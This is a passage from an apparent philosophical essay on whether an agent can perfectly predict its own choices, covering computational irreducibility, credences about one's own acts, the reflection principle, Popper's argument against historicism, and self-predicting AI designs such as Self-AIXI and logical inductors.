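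The test in Lloyd's title consists of four questions that a decider asks itself. Does it make decisions? Does it make them by reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate? Can it simulate itself and other deciders, at least in part? Can it predict its own decisions? Lloyd thinks a decider that answers yes to the first three and no to the last will probably believe it has free will, and that a decider answering yes to all four is lying. But a decider could honestly answer "usually" to the fourth question, because the theorem guarantees only that it will sometimes fail to predict its decisions.

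A thermostat fails Lloyd's test because it can't simulate anything. A phone's operating system seems to pass, and Lloyd accepts this and adds that a system can pass without being conscious.

### Does irreducibility make something an agent?

Wolfram went further than Lloyd by suggesting, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), that irreducibility is the origin of "the apparent freedom of human will". The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord replied that a will may appear free without being free. Krumm and Müller (2021) take this objection seriously in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* and look for a property related to actual freedom.

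Krumm and Müller imagine John, an emotional cook with a repertoire of thousands of breakfasts. Some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One night, scientists scan his flat and his brain, then lock the data in a safe with a powerful computer that simulates him. They can show him a forecast if the simulation finishes before breakfast, or open the safe afterwards and show him that the computer arrived at the omelette he made using only last night's data. Krumm and Müller argue that whether John is free can't depend on how fast the simulation runs.

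Krumm and Müller think the important question is whether the computer had to go through something corresponding to John's thoughts about his wife. If it predicted the omelette by some unrelated route, John has reason to worry that those thoughts were not the source of his choice. If every successful simulation has to contain them, he is in a sense the source of the choice wherever it is computed. Krumm and Müller call this property computational sourcehood. They conjecture that most programs have it, meaning that a universal computer, which can run any program it is given, will typically reproduce a program's output only by going through the program's steps in some form.

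Krumm and Müller did not manage to prove this, or even to state it precisely. The phrase "in some form" is hard to define because someone has to read the program's steps off the computer's memory. If that reader may use any procedure, a clock that only counts will qualify as a simulation of every program, since the reader can see that the clock stands at 500 and then work out what the program does at step 500. If the reader may use only simple procedures, they will miss a computer that goes through every step but encrypts its memory as it goes. Krumm and Müller end by proposing that similar states of the program should correspond to similar states of the computer, but they have no satisfactory definition of "similar".

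Even if the conjecture is true, it applies to far more than agents. A typical payroll program would be the source of its payslips in the same sense that John is the source of his omelette. This doesn't refute Krumm and Müller, who offer sourcehood as only one aspect of free will, but it does mean that sourcehood can't be what distinguishes John from the payroll program.

If sourcehood holds, however, every correct forecast of John contains his thoughts in some form, so he can't forecast himself without producing those thoughts early. Similarly, the agent with the ten-year record couldn't discover that it will give up its religion in year six without first running through something like the argument with its friend. Part of the change might then happen during the forecasting, although simulating a thought may not be the same as thinking it.

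Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, makes the stronger claim that some questions about the future behaviour of any truly autonomous system are undecidable, and that this separates autonomous systems from all others. Azadi calls a system autonomous if its internal state depends on more than its present input, it generates some of its actions from that state, and it both reads from its environment and acts on it.

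A pedestrian crossing meets all three conditions. Its controller counts the seconds since the lights last changed, acts partly on that count, responds to the button and switches the lights. Nobody would call it an agent, and its behaviour is fully decidable, because it has a limited number of states and an engineer can list what it does in each.

Azadi's theorem also requires the system to aim at arbitrary goals. He argues that such a system must be Turing-complete, meaning that it could run any program if it had enough memory. This requirement excludes the crossing, but it may exclude people too, since nobody pursues or could achieve just any goal. A laptop seems to come closer to meeting it. The proof also has a gap. Azadi constructs internal rules that would let a system imitate a universal computer. This shows that *some* systems meeting his three conditions are Turing-complete, but he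 needs to show that all of them are.

His formal definition of irreducibility is also faulty. It requires the shortest program that produces the outcome from the input to be roughly as long, in bits, as the process is in steps. But a program that simply runs the process also produces the outcome, and it can be very short. Rule 30 fits on one line no matter how many rows we run, so it is not irreducible by this definition, and neither is any other fixed rule whose running time keeps growing.

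Even a sound proof that autonomous systems have undecidable futures would not show that every system with an undecidable future is autonomous. Rule 110, another cellular automaton, can carry out any computation if someone sets up its first row correctly. Some questions about what this row of cells will eventually do are therefore undecidable, but that does not make it autonomous.

### Predicting the outline

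The timing argument concerns exact forecasts, but people often need only a rough one. *Prediction* (2010) describes an office containing about 10²⁵ air molecules, each on a path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. We can still safely predict that the air won't collect in one corner.

Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested how far this holds for the 256 "elementary" cellular automata, the family that includes Rules 30, 90, 110 and 150. They grouped the cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for another rule that would produce the coarse picture directly. Running the original automaton and then grouping the result had to give exactly the same picture as grouping the first row and then running the coarse rule.

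Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its row into blocks of three cells and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. A black stretch therefore loses a block at each end with every step of Rule 128 until nothing is left. Someone who knows this can tell from the width of a wide black stretch when it will disappear, even if they can't predict the finer pattern around it.

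Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse rules for 240 of the 256 automata. A coarse rule can be as complicated as the original, so not all 240 are necessarily predictable. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule they knew to be provably irreducible. The easily predictable description they found for it is trivial, because it follows from the fact that Rule 110 never produces the block white-black-white-black-white, so the block cannot appear after the first row. The 16 failures included Rule 30, and the researchers did not know whether a larger search would have succeeded.

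Rule 30 does allow statistical forecasts. Wolfram counted 500,025,038 black cells among the first billion in its centre column. It is reasonable to bet that about half of the next billion will also be black, although nobody has proved this, and nobody knows which cells will be black without running the rule.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's method can predict an outline only if the omitted details never affect it, so two rows of cells that look the same when blurred must continue to look the same. Israeli and Goldenfeld give a simple example, an automaton in which every cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow Rule 110 and the digits follow Rule 128, and neither affects the other, so anyone who ignores the letters can predict the digits easily. Someone's commute may be similar if she takes the same train whatever she thinks about on the way.

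But a cancelled train might also lead the agent to sit next to the friend who argues it out of its religion. One of the largest events in the outline would then depend on a detail that the outline leaves out. So the agent can't assume that large changes will be easier to foresee than small ones.

An agent may also not know how far ahead it can trust its forecasts. In chaotic systems, which Ganguly (2025) considers in *Dual Computational Horizons*, small errors about the present grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, measuring ten times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about three days. Ganguly argues that no agent has a general method for working out how far ahead its predictions will hold. He only sketches a proof, and it covers only methods meant to work in every chaotic environment. In a familiar environment, where the agent knows how fast errors grow, it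 can use his formula to make a reasonable estimate.

### Irreducible but not growing

If someone proved that an agent's behaviour is irreducible in every detail, the agent could not know in advance exactly what it would do over the next ten years. But it might still not develop at all in that time.

For many years, Wolfram's company used finite rows of Rule 30 cells to generate random numbers in its software, and Wolfram reports that no user ever found a genuine failure of randomness. A row of n cells has only 2ⁿ possible states, so it must eventually repeat itself. For the sizes Wolfram tested, the period is roughly 2 to the power of 0.63n. If the same formula holds for 100 cells, the row could run for about 9 × 10¹⁸ steps before repeating. Someone looking at a stretch of its output could not tell whether it came early or late in the run. Even if nobody ever finds a shortcut through those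 steps, the row won't learn anything along the way, and it has no values that could change.

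## Can an agent be certain what it will choose and still choose it?

An agent may overcome these obstacles for a particular choice. Suppose it correctly predicts, with certainty, that it will accept a job in Leeds on Friday, and knowing this doesn't change what it will do. Several philosophers have argued that the agent then has nothing left to choose, because nobody can deliberate about whether to do something while already knowing whether they will.

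Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart defended a version of this view in 1958. White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* quotes their claim that a man who predicts his own actions with certainty from past evidence implies that those actions will be to some degree involuntary. The decision theorists Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi later made a stronger claim, which Levi summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. On the weak thesis, someone choosing between options must regard each as a serious possibility, so she can be certain that she will take one of them, but not which one. On the strong thesis, she should not even assign them probabilities.

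The weak thesis alone rules out perfect self-prediction of a choice while the agent is making it. Levi and Spohn also defend the strong thesis, partly with an argument about betting.

### Betting on oneself

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and decision theorists often measure it by how much someone will pay for a bet. A woman who will pay up to 30p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains has a credence of 0.3 in rain. She will pay up to £3 for a ticket that pays £10, which gives the same credence.

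Now suppose the ticket is on her own choice. Act A is worth 10 to her and act B is worth 9, so without a bet she is sure to do A. Someone offers her a ticket that pays 3 if she does B. If she buys it at price p and does B, she ends up with 9 + 3 − p, which is more than 10 whenever p is below 2. So she will pay any price below 2, and then do B. Because she will pay up to 2 for a ticket that pays 3, the usual method assigns her a credence of two thirds that she will do B. But before the offer she was sure she wouldn't do B, and once she has bought the ticket she is sure she will.

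The figure also depends on the size of the prize. She will pay up to 9 for a ticket that pays 10 if she does B, which gives a credence of 0.9, but she will pay nothing for a ticket that pays 1. She will pay up to 3 for a ticket that pays 3 if she does A, since she can collect the money by doing what she already wanted to do, and this gives a credence of 1 in A. Her credences in A and B should add up to 1, but with prizes of 3 they add up to one and two thirds.

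Levi's own argument concerns A, the act the agent prefers. If she will pay the full prize for a ticket on A, and her credence is whatever her betting shows it to be, then she is certain that she will do A. By the weak thesis, B is then no longer an option for her. The same would happen in every decision. The worse options would drop out before she could reject them, so the rules of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this with the strong thesis, which denies that she should have credences about her options. He claims only that such credences are useless to her deliberation, not that they are incoherent.

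In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Wlodek Rabinowicz objected to the betting argument. As Levi quotes him, the relevant price is what the agent would pay for the ticket by itself, and an agent who doubts that she will do A after buying it may well refuse to pay the full prize. Levi replies that if she is really choosing, she can choose the ticket and the act together, so she has nothing to doubt. If she can't choose both, the act isn't under her control, and she may bet on it as she would on a stranger's act.

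Levi seems right about what the woman will pay. But offering someone money to do B is a poor way to find out whether she was going to do B anyway. The argument shows that betting doesn't measure her expectations about her own choice. To conclude that she has no such expectations, we would also have to assume that a credence is nothing more than a disposition to bet.

### Are such credences useless?

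Levi and Spohn also argue that a credence about one's own choice is of no use in making that choice. White agrees, and gives the example of someone lying in bed who judges that she will probably stay there. If she treats this as a reason to get up, and gets up, she falsifies the judgement she acted on. The judgement isn't a reason to stay in bed either, because she regards the choice as hers and so can overturn the prediction.

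James Joyce, another decision theorist, agrees that "I will probably do it, so I should" is always bad reasoning. But he sees no need to ban the probability, since the standard formula for expected value already ignores it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* gives the formula as

Exp(A) = Σ P(S‖A) × u(A, S).

For each state S that the world might be in, we multiply the probability of S given that she does A by the value of doing A in that state, and add up the results. This calculation doesn't include the probability that she will do A, so she could be 99% sure of staying in bed and getting up could still have the highest total.

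The same post describes an exception, a rebel called Bob who enjoys doing the opposite of what people predict. If he also enjoys defying his own expectations, those expectations affect how much he would enjoy each option, so it isn't a fallacy for him to take them into account.

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues that banning credences about what one will choose while one is deliberating would have strange consequences. On Monday a diner may be 50% confident that she will order red wine on Friday. Under the ban, she would have to drop that credence when she starts deliberating on Friday evening and form a new one once she has decided, although she has gained no new evidence about wine. Even while deliberating, she can surely judge that she is more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol.

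The ban also extends to other beliefs. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, believing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he may not have a credence about where he will go, he may not have one about whether she will worry. In another of his cases, someone knows a great deal about a person's situation and has worked out how likely that person is to choose each option. He then discovers that he is that person. It would be odd if this discovery made everything he had worked out unavailable to him.

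Yang Liu and Huw Price, who defend the thesis, think much of the disagreement is about words. In *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, they argue that the thesis holds if we define a credence by its role in guiding action, as Frank Ramsey did, but fails if we extend the definition slightly. They trace the thesis to what philosophers call transparency. For example, a woman asked whether she means to go to a party answers by thinking about the party, not by examining herself. They find the same idea in Joyce, who holds that a free agent's beliefs about her own act need not match the evidence she had beforehand.

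This seems a fair resolution, but it mostly concerns credences between 0 and 1. Someone who is 99% sure of taking the job in Leeds can still treat the other 1% as a real possibility, while a perfect self-predictor is certain and has no remaining probability to treat that way.

### Two questions about the same act

Hieronymi (2026) discusses certainty in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft essay on cases in which people expect to do what they also want to do. She begins with a player who believes that she will lose a match, and who may have reached this belief through either of two kinds of reason. She may have evidence that she will lose, such as her opponent's strength, or she may have decided to throw the match because of something that speaks in favour of losing, such as a bribe. The evidence bears on *whether she will lose*, which anyone can ask about her, while the bribe bears on *whether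 to lose*, which only she can settle.

Evidence that an agent will do something, however strong, is not a decision to do it. Hieronymi imagines a volunteer whose brain contains a chip through which neuroscientists can control her thoughts. They tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. To walk intentionally, she still has to decide to walk, and she will decide by thinking about what is good about walking. She can expect to make that decision because the chip is reliable, but the chip's reliability doesn't give her a reason to walk.

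Philosophers influenced by Kant have concluded that prediction and decision belong to separate standpoints, and that a person has to leave one to take up the other. Hieronymi thinks this goes too far, because people routinely use predictions about themselves in their decisions. For example, a player who expects to lose anyway may throw the match to save her strength.

Hieronymi's main examples are what she calls the happy cases. A woman is completely certain that she will marry her partner, and she wants nothing else. She has not yet decided, and it would be absurd for her to skip the decision because she knows how it will go. The usual objection is that she must regard the future as open in order to decide, and she can't regard it as both open and certain. Hieronymi replies that "open" only has to mean that the future depends on her decision. Neither her eventual death, which is certain,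 nor a 30% risk of a genetic illness that nothing she does can change depends on her decision. Her marriage does depend on it and is still certain, partly because the decision itself is certain.

She also doesn't have to imagine walking away from the wedding. Someone who answers "yes" when asked whether two times two is four rules out "no" without having to imagine a world in which it is five.

Hieronymi admits, though, that if the woman predicts her decision by going through the reasons that will persuade her, and finds them persuasive, she seems to have already decided. Hieronymi therefore turns to testimony for a case in which certainty comes before the decision. A friend who knows someone well tells her that she will adopt a child. She trusts the friend and is sure that it's true, but she doesn't yet see her reasons the way the friend expects her to. As she gradually comes to see them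 that way, she has no reason to become less confident in the friend's forecast, and nothing forces her to put it out of her mind.

This is convincing for a forecast that comes from a friend, but in perfect self-prediction the agent makes the forecast itself. If the agent with the job offer forecasts Friday's choice by weighing Friday's reasons, it has probably chosen by the time it finishes, and on Friday it only has to sign. It could avoid choosing early by predicting from its habits instead, as Lloyd could have done with his lunches in Santa Fe. Or one part of the agent could do the calculation and pass on only the result, which the deciding part would treat much like a friend's forecast. In both cases the agent knows what it will choose without yet seeing why that choice will seem right.

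### A book with the reasons in it

The reader of Goldman's book of life tried to prove it wrong, and only an accident kept it right. Suppose another reader has no wish to defy his book. He is leaning towards a job in Hull when he reads that at four o'clock on the coming Friday he accepts one in Leeds. Because the book has never been wrong, he is now certain he will go to Leeds, but he still has no reason to prefer it. On Thursday his sister phones to say she is moving there, and this persuades him. He has changed his mind for a reason, even though he knew beforehand what he would choose.

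If he had also read the entry for Thursday, he could have made up his mind as soon as he learned about his sister, just as the agent with the ten-year record might give up its religion as soon as it reads the argument that will persuade it. He can be certain what he will do and still have something to decide, but the more he reads in his book about his reasons, the less he has left to decide later.

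Philosophers of religion have asked whether a god that had always known everything it would do could be an agent at all. Richard Taylor argued that such a god could not deliberate, and Tomis Kapitan argued that it could not even act intentionally. David Hunt disagreed with both, arguing that foreknowledge does not rule out agency.

Taylor's conclusion seems the more secure of the two. Deliberating means going from undecided to decided, and a being that had always known its acts and its reasons for them would never have been undecided. But people often act intentionally without deliberating. A mother who pulls her child back from the road acts for a good reason without considering alternatives. A foreknowing god could act for reasons in the same way, as long as its foreknowledge was based on those reasons and did not replace them. However, if it had known all its reasons from the start, it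 could never change its mind.

### Forecasts the agent does not like

People often foresee choices they would rather not make. In Hieronymi's unhappy cases, someone has evidence that she will do one thing and reasons to do another. A parent thinks she should let her child cry but knows she won't. Professor Procrastinate, a familiar character in this literature, has good reason to write a review but knows he will put it off. Hieronymi attributes the trouble to a kind of disunity. The parent cannot count on herself, so she has to plan around her later decision as if someone else were going to make it. She might leave her partner in charge of the child, and Procrastinate might turn down the review.

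Some philosophers regard such planning as an evasion. Berislav Marušić argues that if we settle something that is up to us by looking at the evidence, we treat it as though it were not up to us. White answers with the case of a woman who would like to phone her mother on Mother's Day but usually ends up saying something cruel. She can't settle now how she will speak on the call, because she would probably abandon any resolution she made. She can recognize this and still accept that she would be responsible for every word.

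It may therefore be right for her to send an email. Suppose a kind call is worth 10, an email 4 and a cruel call −20. If the chance that she will be cruel is p, the call is worth on average 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p. The email is better when p is above 20%.

White thinks that this calculation can permit too much. Pierre has a friend's secret and is bad at keeping secrets. He expects to let it out sooner or later, so he tells it now, when it will get a laugh. The best course would be to keep the secret, the second best is to tell it for a laugh, and the worst is to tell it later for nothing. The laugh is a reason to tell the secret now rather than later. But it is also a reason to tell the secret rather than keep it, and Pierre's duty to his friend has already outweighed that reason. White's rule is that a reason outweighed in this way can't count in favour of the second-best course. The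 rule permits the email, because sparing the mother's feelings is no reason to prefer an email to a kind call. It would also permit Pierre to tell the secret now if he did so because telling it later would do his friend more harm.

White's caller relies on a conditional forecast that she will be cruel if she phones. She sends an email instead, so the forecast is never tested. The entries in the ten-year record, however, are unconditional. The record can include her phoning on Sunday and being cruel only if she will do so even after reading the entry. If the entry would have made her send an email, a correct record would have contained the email. The only mistakes the record could contain are therefore those she will make despite reading about them. Hieronymi also considers this case, in which the temptation arrives as predicted and the person gives in, and calls it ordinary weakness of will,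 "no more puzzling for having been entirely predictable".

Predicting that one will fail can also weaken one's resolve. The philosopher Richard Holton argues that determinism by itself gives no one a reason to give up, but that knowing what one will do might. Trying is hard work, and it seems pointless to someone who knows she will fail. White's example of Patty shows how this could begin. She is quitting smoking but knows she will probably relapse, so she keeps her nearly full packet to avoid wasting ten dollars. The packet is then in the house whenever she craves a cigarette.

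Whether Patty should resign herself depends on why the forecast is true. If she would relapse however hard she tried, she might reasonably save herself the effort. But perhaps she will relapse if she expects to relapse, and succeed if she expects to succeed. Both forecasts are then fixed points, and neither is independent evidence of what she will do. If she gives up because she is "going to relapse anyway", she is treating her own decision as a fact she has discovered, which is a form of what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith.

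### Agents designed to predict themselves

Computer scientists have described agents that assign probabilities to their own acts and still choose. Most of this work starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 and that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks its actions by searching through all their possible consequences.

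*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al., 2023) replaces most of this search with self-prediction. Its agent, Self-AIXI, has a set of hypotheses about its environment and a separate set, its self-model, about its own policy (the rule that determines what it does in each situation). For each action it could take now, Self-AIXI estimates the total reward it would get by taking that action and then behaving as the self-model predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate, then updates the self-model on that action.

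Suppose an agent has two hypotheses about itself. The first, with a weight of 0.8, is that it picks coffee nine times in ten. The second, with a weight of 0.2, is that it picks coffee one time in ten. Its credence that it will pick coffee is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. As Joyce said, this credence plays no part when the agent compares the drinks. It expects more reward from tea, so it picks tea. Tea was nine times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, so the second hypothesis's weight rises from 0.2 to about 0.69, and the agent's credence that it will pick coffee next time falls to about 0.35.

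Self-AIXI's choices do, however, depend on its predictions of its *later* acts. It would judge a phone call to its mother by what it expects to say, as White's caller does, whereas AIXI would judge the call by the best thing it could say. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning works this way too, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow.

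Even when Self-AIXI relies on poor predictions of its own behaviour, its choices should improve. Each time it chooses better than its self-model predicted, the self-model learns from the choice and predicts better ones in future. Catt and colleagues offer a proof that Self-AIXI will eventually do as well as AIXI on average. In their experiments, a simplified Self-AIXI beat a simplified AIXI in three environments and equalled it in two others.

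The proof assumes, among other things, that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers. This is hard to arrange because the policy depends on the whole set of hypotheses. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls some of the assumptions unjustified and proposes a version that sometimes acts at random. A weaker result holds for this version without those assumptions.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) models the agent as part of the world it predicts. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself. When it acts, it rules out the universes in which it would have done something else, so its choice is also evidence about everything around it.

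This makes a difference when the agent meets an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that keeps its beliefs about itself separate, and thinks the copy is equally likely to cooperate or defect, expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it defects. The embedded agent knows that the copy will make the same choice it does, so it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates.

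Meulemans and colleagues describe two versions of such an agent. One searches through all its possible future actions and ignores its self-model when choosing, although the self-model can still learn to predict the agent accurately. The other looks one step ahead and uses the self-model for everything after that, as Self-AIXI does.

Neither version can be completely certain of its next act. To work out how likely a result is if it cooperates, the agent divides the probability that it cooperates and gets that result by the probability that it cooperates. If it is certain that it will defect, it has to divide by zero and can't evaluate cooperating. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that every possible course of events must have a probability above zero.

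This is close to Levi's weak thesis, but it rests on a formula that Hájek rejects as a general account of conditional probability. The agent also needs very little uncertainty. It is enough to give a tiny weight to a universe in which everything, including the agent's own behaviour, is random. If the true universe is among its hypotheses, its predictions of its own acts become arbitrarily accurate, and it keeps choosing in exactly the same way.

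The version that uses its self-model also learns from its own improvements, so it comes to predict that it will keep improving. Its later actions will depend on observations it hasn't made yet. It can therefore expect to choose better next year without knowing what it will choose.

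## Can an agent foresee what it will learn?

An agent that expects to choose better next year, but doesn't know what it will choose, lacks the knowledge it will gain in the meantime. Popper thought that nobody could have such knowledge in advance. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he concluded that nobody can predict the course of history either.

By "historicism" Popper meant the view that social scientists should discover the laws of history and use them to foretell its next stages. He had worked out his main arguments against it by 1935, but, as *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts, he later thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the book's preface he claimed that he had now refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". His refutation goes like this:

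1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can tell us how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the course of history.

The growth of knowledge clearly influences history. For example, the size of the world's population in 2000 depended on cheap fertiliser, which Fritz Haber made possible in 1909 by discovering how to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air. New knowledge also influences individual lives, since what a woman does on Monday may depend on what her doctor told her on Friday.

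Popper argued that we can't predict how knowledge will grow, because we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow. This premise is true by definition, because if we already know something today, we won't find it out tomorrow. But for the same reason, it doesn't show that anyone will find out anything tomorrow. An agent that already knew everything it would ever know would not contradict it. So the agent with the ten-year record will either learn something it can't yet foresee in full or learn nothing.

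Popper also claimed that no predictor, human or mechanical, can foresee its own future results, which would rule out the second possibility. But he based this claim on his 1950 argument about self-describing machines, to which Rummens and Cuypers had a good reply.

Popper accepted that his argument applies only to events that depend on new knowledge, so it doesn't rule out forecasting tides or school holidays. It also concerns only what humanity as a whole will come to know, so a maths teacher can still say in September what her pupils will know by June, because she already knows it. Mises Wire mentions another possible limit, the objection that Marx made no unconditional predictions and only described tendencies that weren't inevitable. That limit doesn't exempt the ten-year record, because its entries are unconditional.

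### Inventing the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave Popper's argument its best-known example in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people are talking in the Stone Age, and one predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the spokes, the hub and the axle, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict an invention, because predicting it includes saying what it is, which amounts to inventing it.

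But the man could have predicted that within ten years someone would find an easier way to move heavy stones. People make forecasts of this kind all the time. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its organisers expected to read the whole sequence of human DNA within about fifteen years and knew roughly what methods they would use. They finished in 2003, roughly as they had predicted, although none of them could have written out the sequence in advance.

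MacIntyre could accept this, because his argument is about radically new concepts. Biologists in 1990 already knew that the sequence would consist of four chemical letters, so they could describe every possible result and only had to find out which was correct. The man in the Stone Age could not have listed the wheel among the possible results without inventing it, so he could at most have allowed for "something I haven't thought of".

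People can sometimes state a discovery exactly, long before anyone makes it. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his "last theorem" in the seventeenth century, and Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. A mathematician in 1900 could have predicted that someone would prove Fermat's last theorem before the century ended. But to be certain of this, she would also have had to be certain that the theorem was true, because nobody can prove a falsehood, so she would already have known Wiles's result, though not his proof.

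### Expecting to change one's mind

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for such cases in 1984, called the reflection principle. He defended it again a decade later, as van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*. In its exact form it concerns an agent's present credence P in some claim A and its credence pₜ at a later time t:

P(A | pₜ(A) = x) = x.

The agent's present credence in A, on the assumption that its later credence in A will be x, should also be x. If the agent doesn't know what its later credence will be, its present credence should equal the average of the possible later credences, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

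Suppose an agent wants to know whether a mountain road is open and is about to ask a neighbour, who is right four times out of five. The agent thinks he is equally likely to say that the road is open or closed. Its credence that the road is open will be 0.8 if he says it is open and 0.2 if he says it is closed, so its credence now should be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The agent is certain that its credence will change by 0.3, but it cannot predict whether it will rise or fall.

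An agent may also be fairly confident about which way its credence will move, as long as it expects a larger move in the other direction if it is wrong. If its credence is 0.85, it can think there is a 90% chance that the credence will rise to 0.9, provided that the credence will otherwise fall to 0.4. The average is still (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.4) = 0.85.

But if the agent is certain that its credence will be 0.8, there is only one value to average, so its credence should already be 0.8, which leaves nothing to change. Van Fraassen illustrates this with a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news. Someone studies the forecaster's manual for revising his forecasts overnight and finds that, whatever data come in, the morning forecast will be above 80%. We can tell that something is wrong with the evening forecast without knowing tomorrow's weather.

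This makes the worry about the agent's religion more exact. If the record shows that the agent will be almost certain in year six that there is no god, and the agent trusts its year-six judgement, it should be almost certain today, even if the record leaves out the friend's argument.

Some philosophers think this asks too much. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) discusses a case that Luc Bovens suggested. A scientist at a small-town university believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but she knows that scientists in her position usually come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs argues that if she expects the contrary evidence to be true and not misleading, she should doubt the hypothesis already, even though it may seem that she should stand by it until that evidence arrives.

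Briggs seems right, because learning from a reliable source that there is good evidence against a hypothesis is itself evidence against it. But the scientist won't find out what is wrong with her hypothesis for another three months. Similarly, the agent could lose its faith today and not understand why it was mistaken until year six.

### Distrusting one's later self

An agent shouldn't adopt its later opinions if it expects to be confused when it holds them. Briggs collects several examples. In David Christensen's, a man is certain that he will take a drug called LSQ, which makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Under the reflection principle, he should be 99% sure now that he can fly. In William Talbott's, a woman eating spaghetti knows that she will eventually forget this dinner and remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten. Her credence that she had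 it tonight will then be 0.1, but that gives her no reason to doubt now that she is eating spaghetti.

Even an agent with a perfect memory may foresee becoming less certain. In an example by Frank Arntzenius, monks toss a coin to decide whether to take a traveller to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories of the voyage with memories of the mountains. She goes through the mountains, and on the way she knows how the coin landed. But once she arrives, she will have no way to tell real memories from false ones, so her credence that she came through the mountains will fall to one half.

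Briggs therefore adds two conditions. The reflection principle applies only if the agent is certain that it will respond to new evidence in the way it now considers correct, and that whatever it then takes to be evidence will be true. An agent that nearly meets these conditions should come close to adopting its later opinion.

Briggs works this out for Patrick Maher's example of Persi, a magician so persuasive that his listener will be completely certain of whatever he tells her about a coin toss. The listener is 90% sure Persi knows how the coin landed, and assumes he will guess if he doesn't. If he tells her it landed heads, the chance that he is right is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. So on the assumption that she will later be certain of heads, she should be 95% sure of it now.

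It is not always clear whether a change is an improvement. Briggs imagines an agnostic who expects to become 90% sure that God exists if she studies at William James University, where all the professors think that people may choose what to believe. Whether she should take her predicted confidence as evidence that God exists depends on whether she expects the university to correct her standards of evidence or to ruin them.

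Van Fraassen tries to defend the principle without exceptions. He argues that it covers only an agent's own opinions, and that people talking in their sleep or repeating what a hypnotist has planted in their minds aren't expressing their own. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, calls this a "strange recourse" and restricts the principle to changes that the agent itself regards as improvements. For changes for the worse, Spohn proposes the reverse principle, that the later self should trust the earlier one. If the woman who has forgotten her spaghetti finds it mentioned in her old diary, she should believe the diary.

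Spohn's proposal brings out a difference between gaining knowledge and losing it. The woman can foresee exactly what she will forget, and when, without forgetting it any sooner. But if she foresaw in the same detail what she was going to learn, she would already know it.

Van Fraassen has another defence, for people who can still influence their future opinions. He imagines a scientist who rejects materialism and whose team has discovered that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe it. The scientist also learns that his own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks the scientist should reply that, having been warned, he will take care to change his mind only for good reasons.

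This is a sensible reply for the scientist, but it would not help a perfect self-predictor. If its record shows that it will become a materialist in year three, it will do so despite having read the warning. It may have good reasons, in which case it should start to believe in materialism now, or its resolution may fail, in which case it can only expect its judgement to get worse. Either way, it can't expect to discover in year three whether materialism is true.

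### Learning by thinking

Spohn's principles cover only empirical matters, and he thinks mathematics needs other methods. But agents can also learn by thinking, without observing anything new. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer that works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. Someone who knows exactly what program it runs may still not know what it will output, because she hasn't had time to do the calculation.

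Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty. If one claim follows logically from another, a coherent agent must be at least as sure of the claim that follows. Every mathematical truth follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent must be as sure of the correct digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

An agent that knew its own program and everything it would ever observe might likewise be unsure what it would do until it had worked it out.

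Garrabrant and colleagues describe a "logical inductor", a reasoner that can hold sensible credences in mathematical statements before they are proved or disproved. It treats its credences as market prices. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A slow process proves theorems one by one, while traders buy and sell shares in statements it hasn't reached yet. The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no trader using a strategy that can be computed reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount of money.

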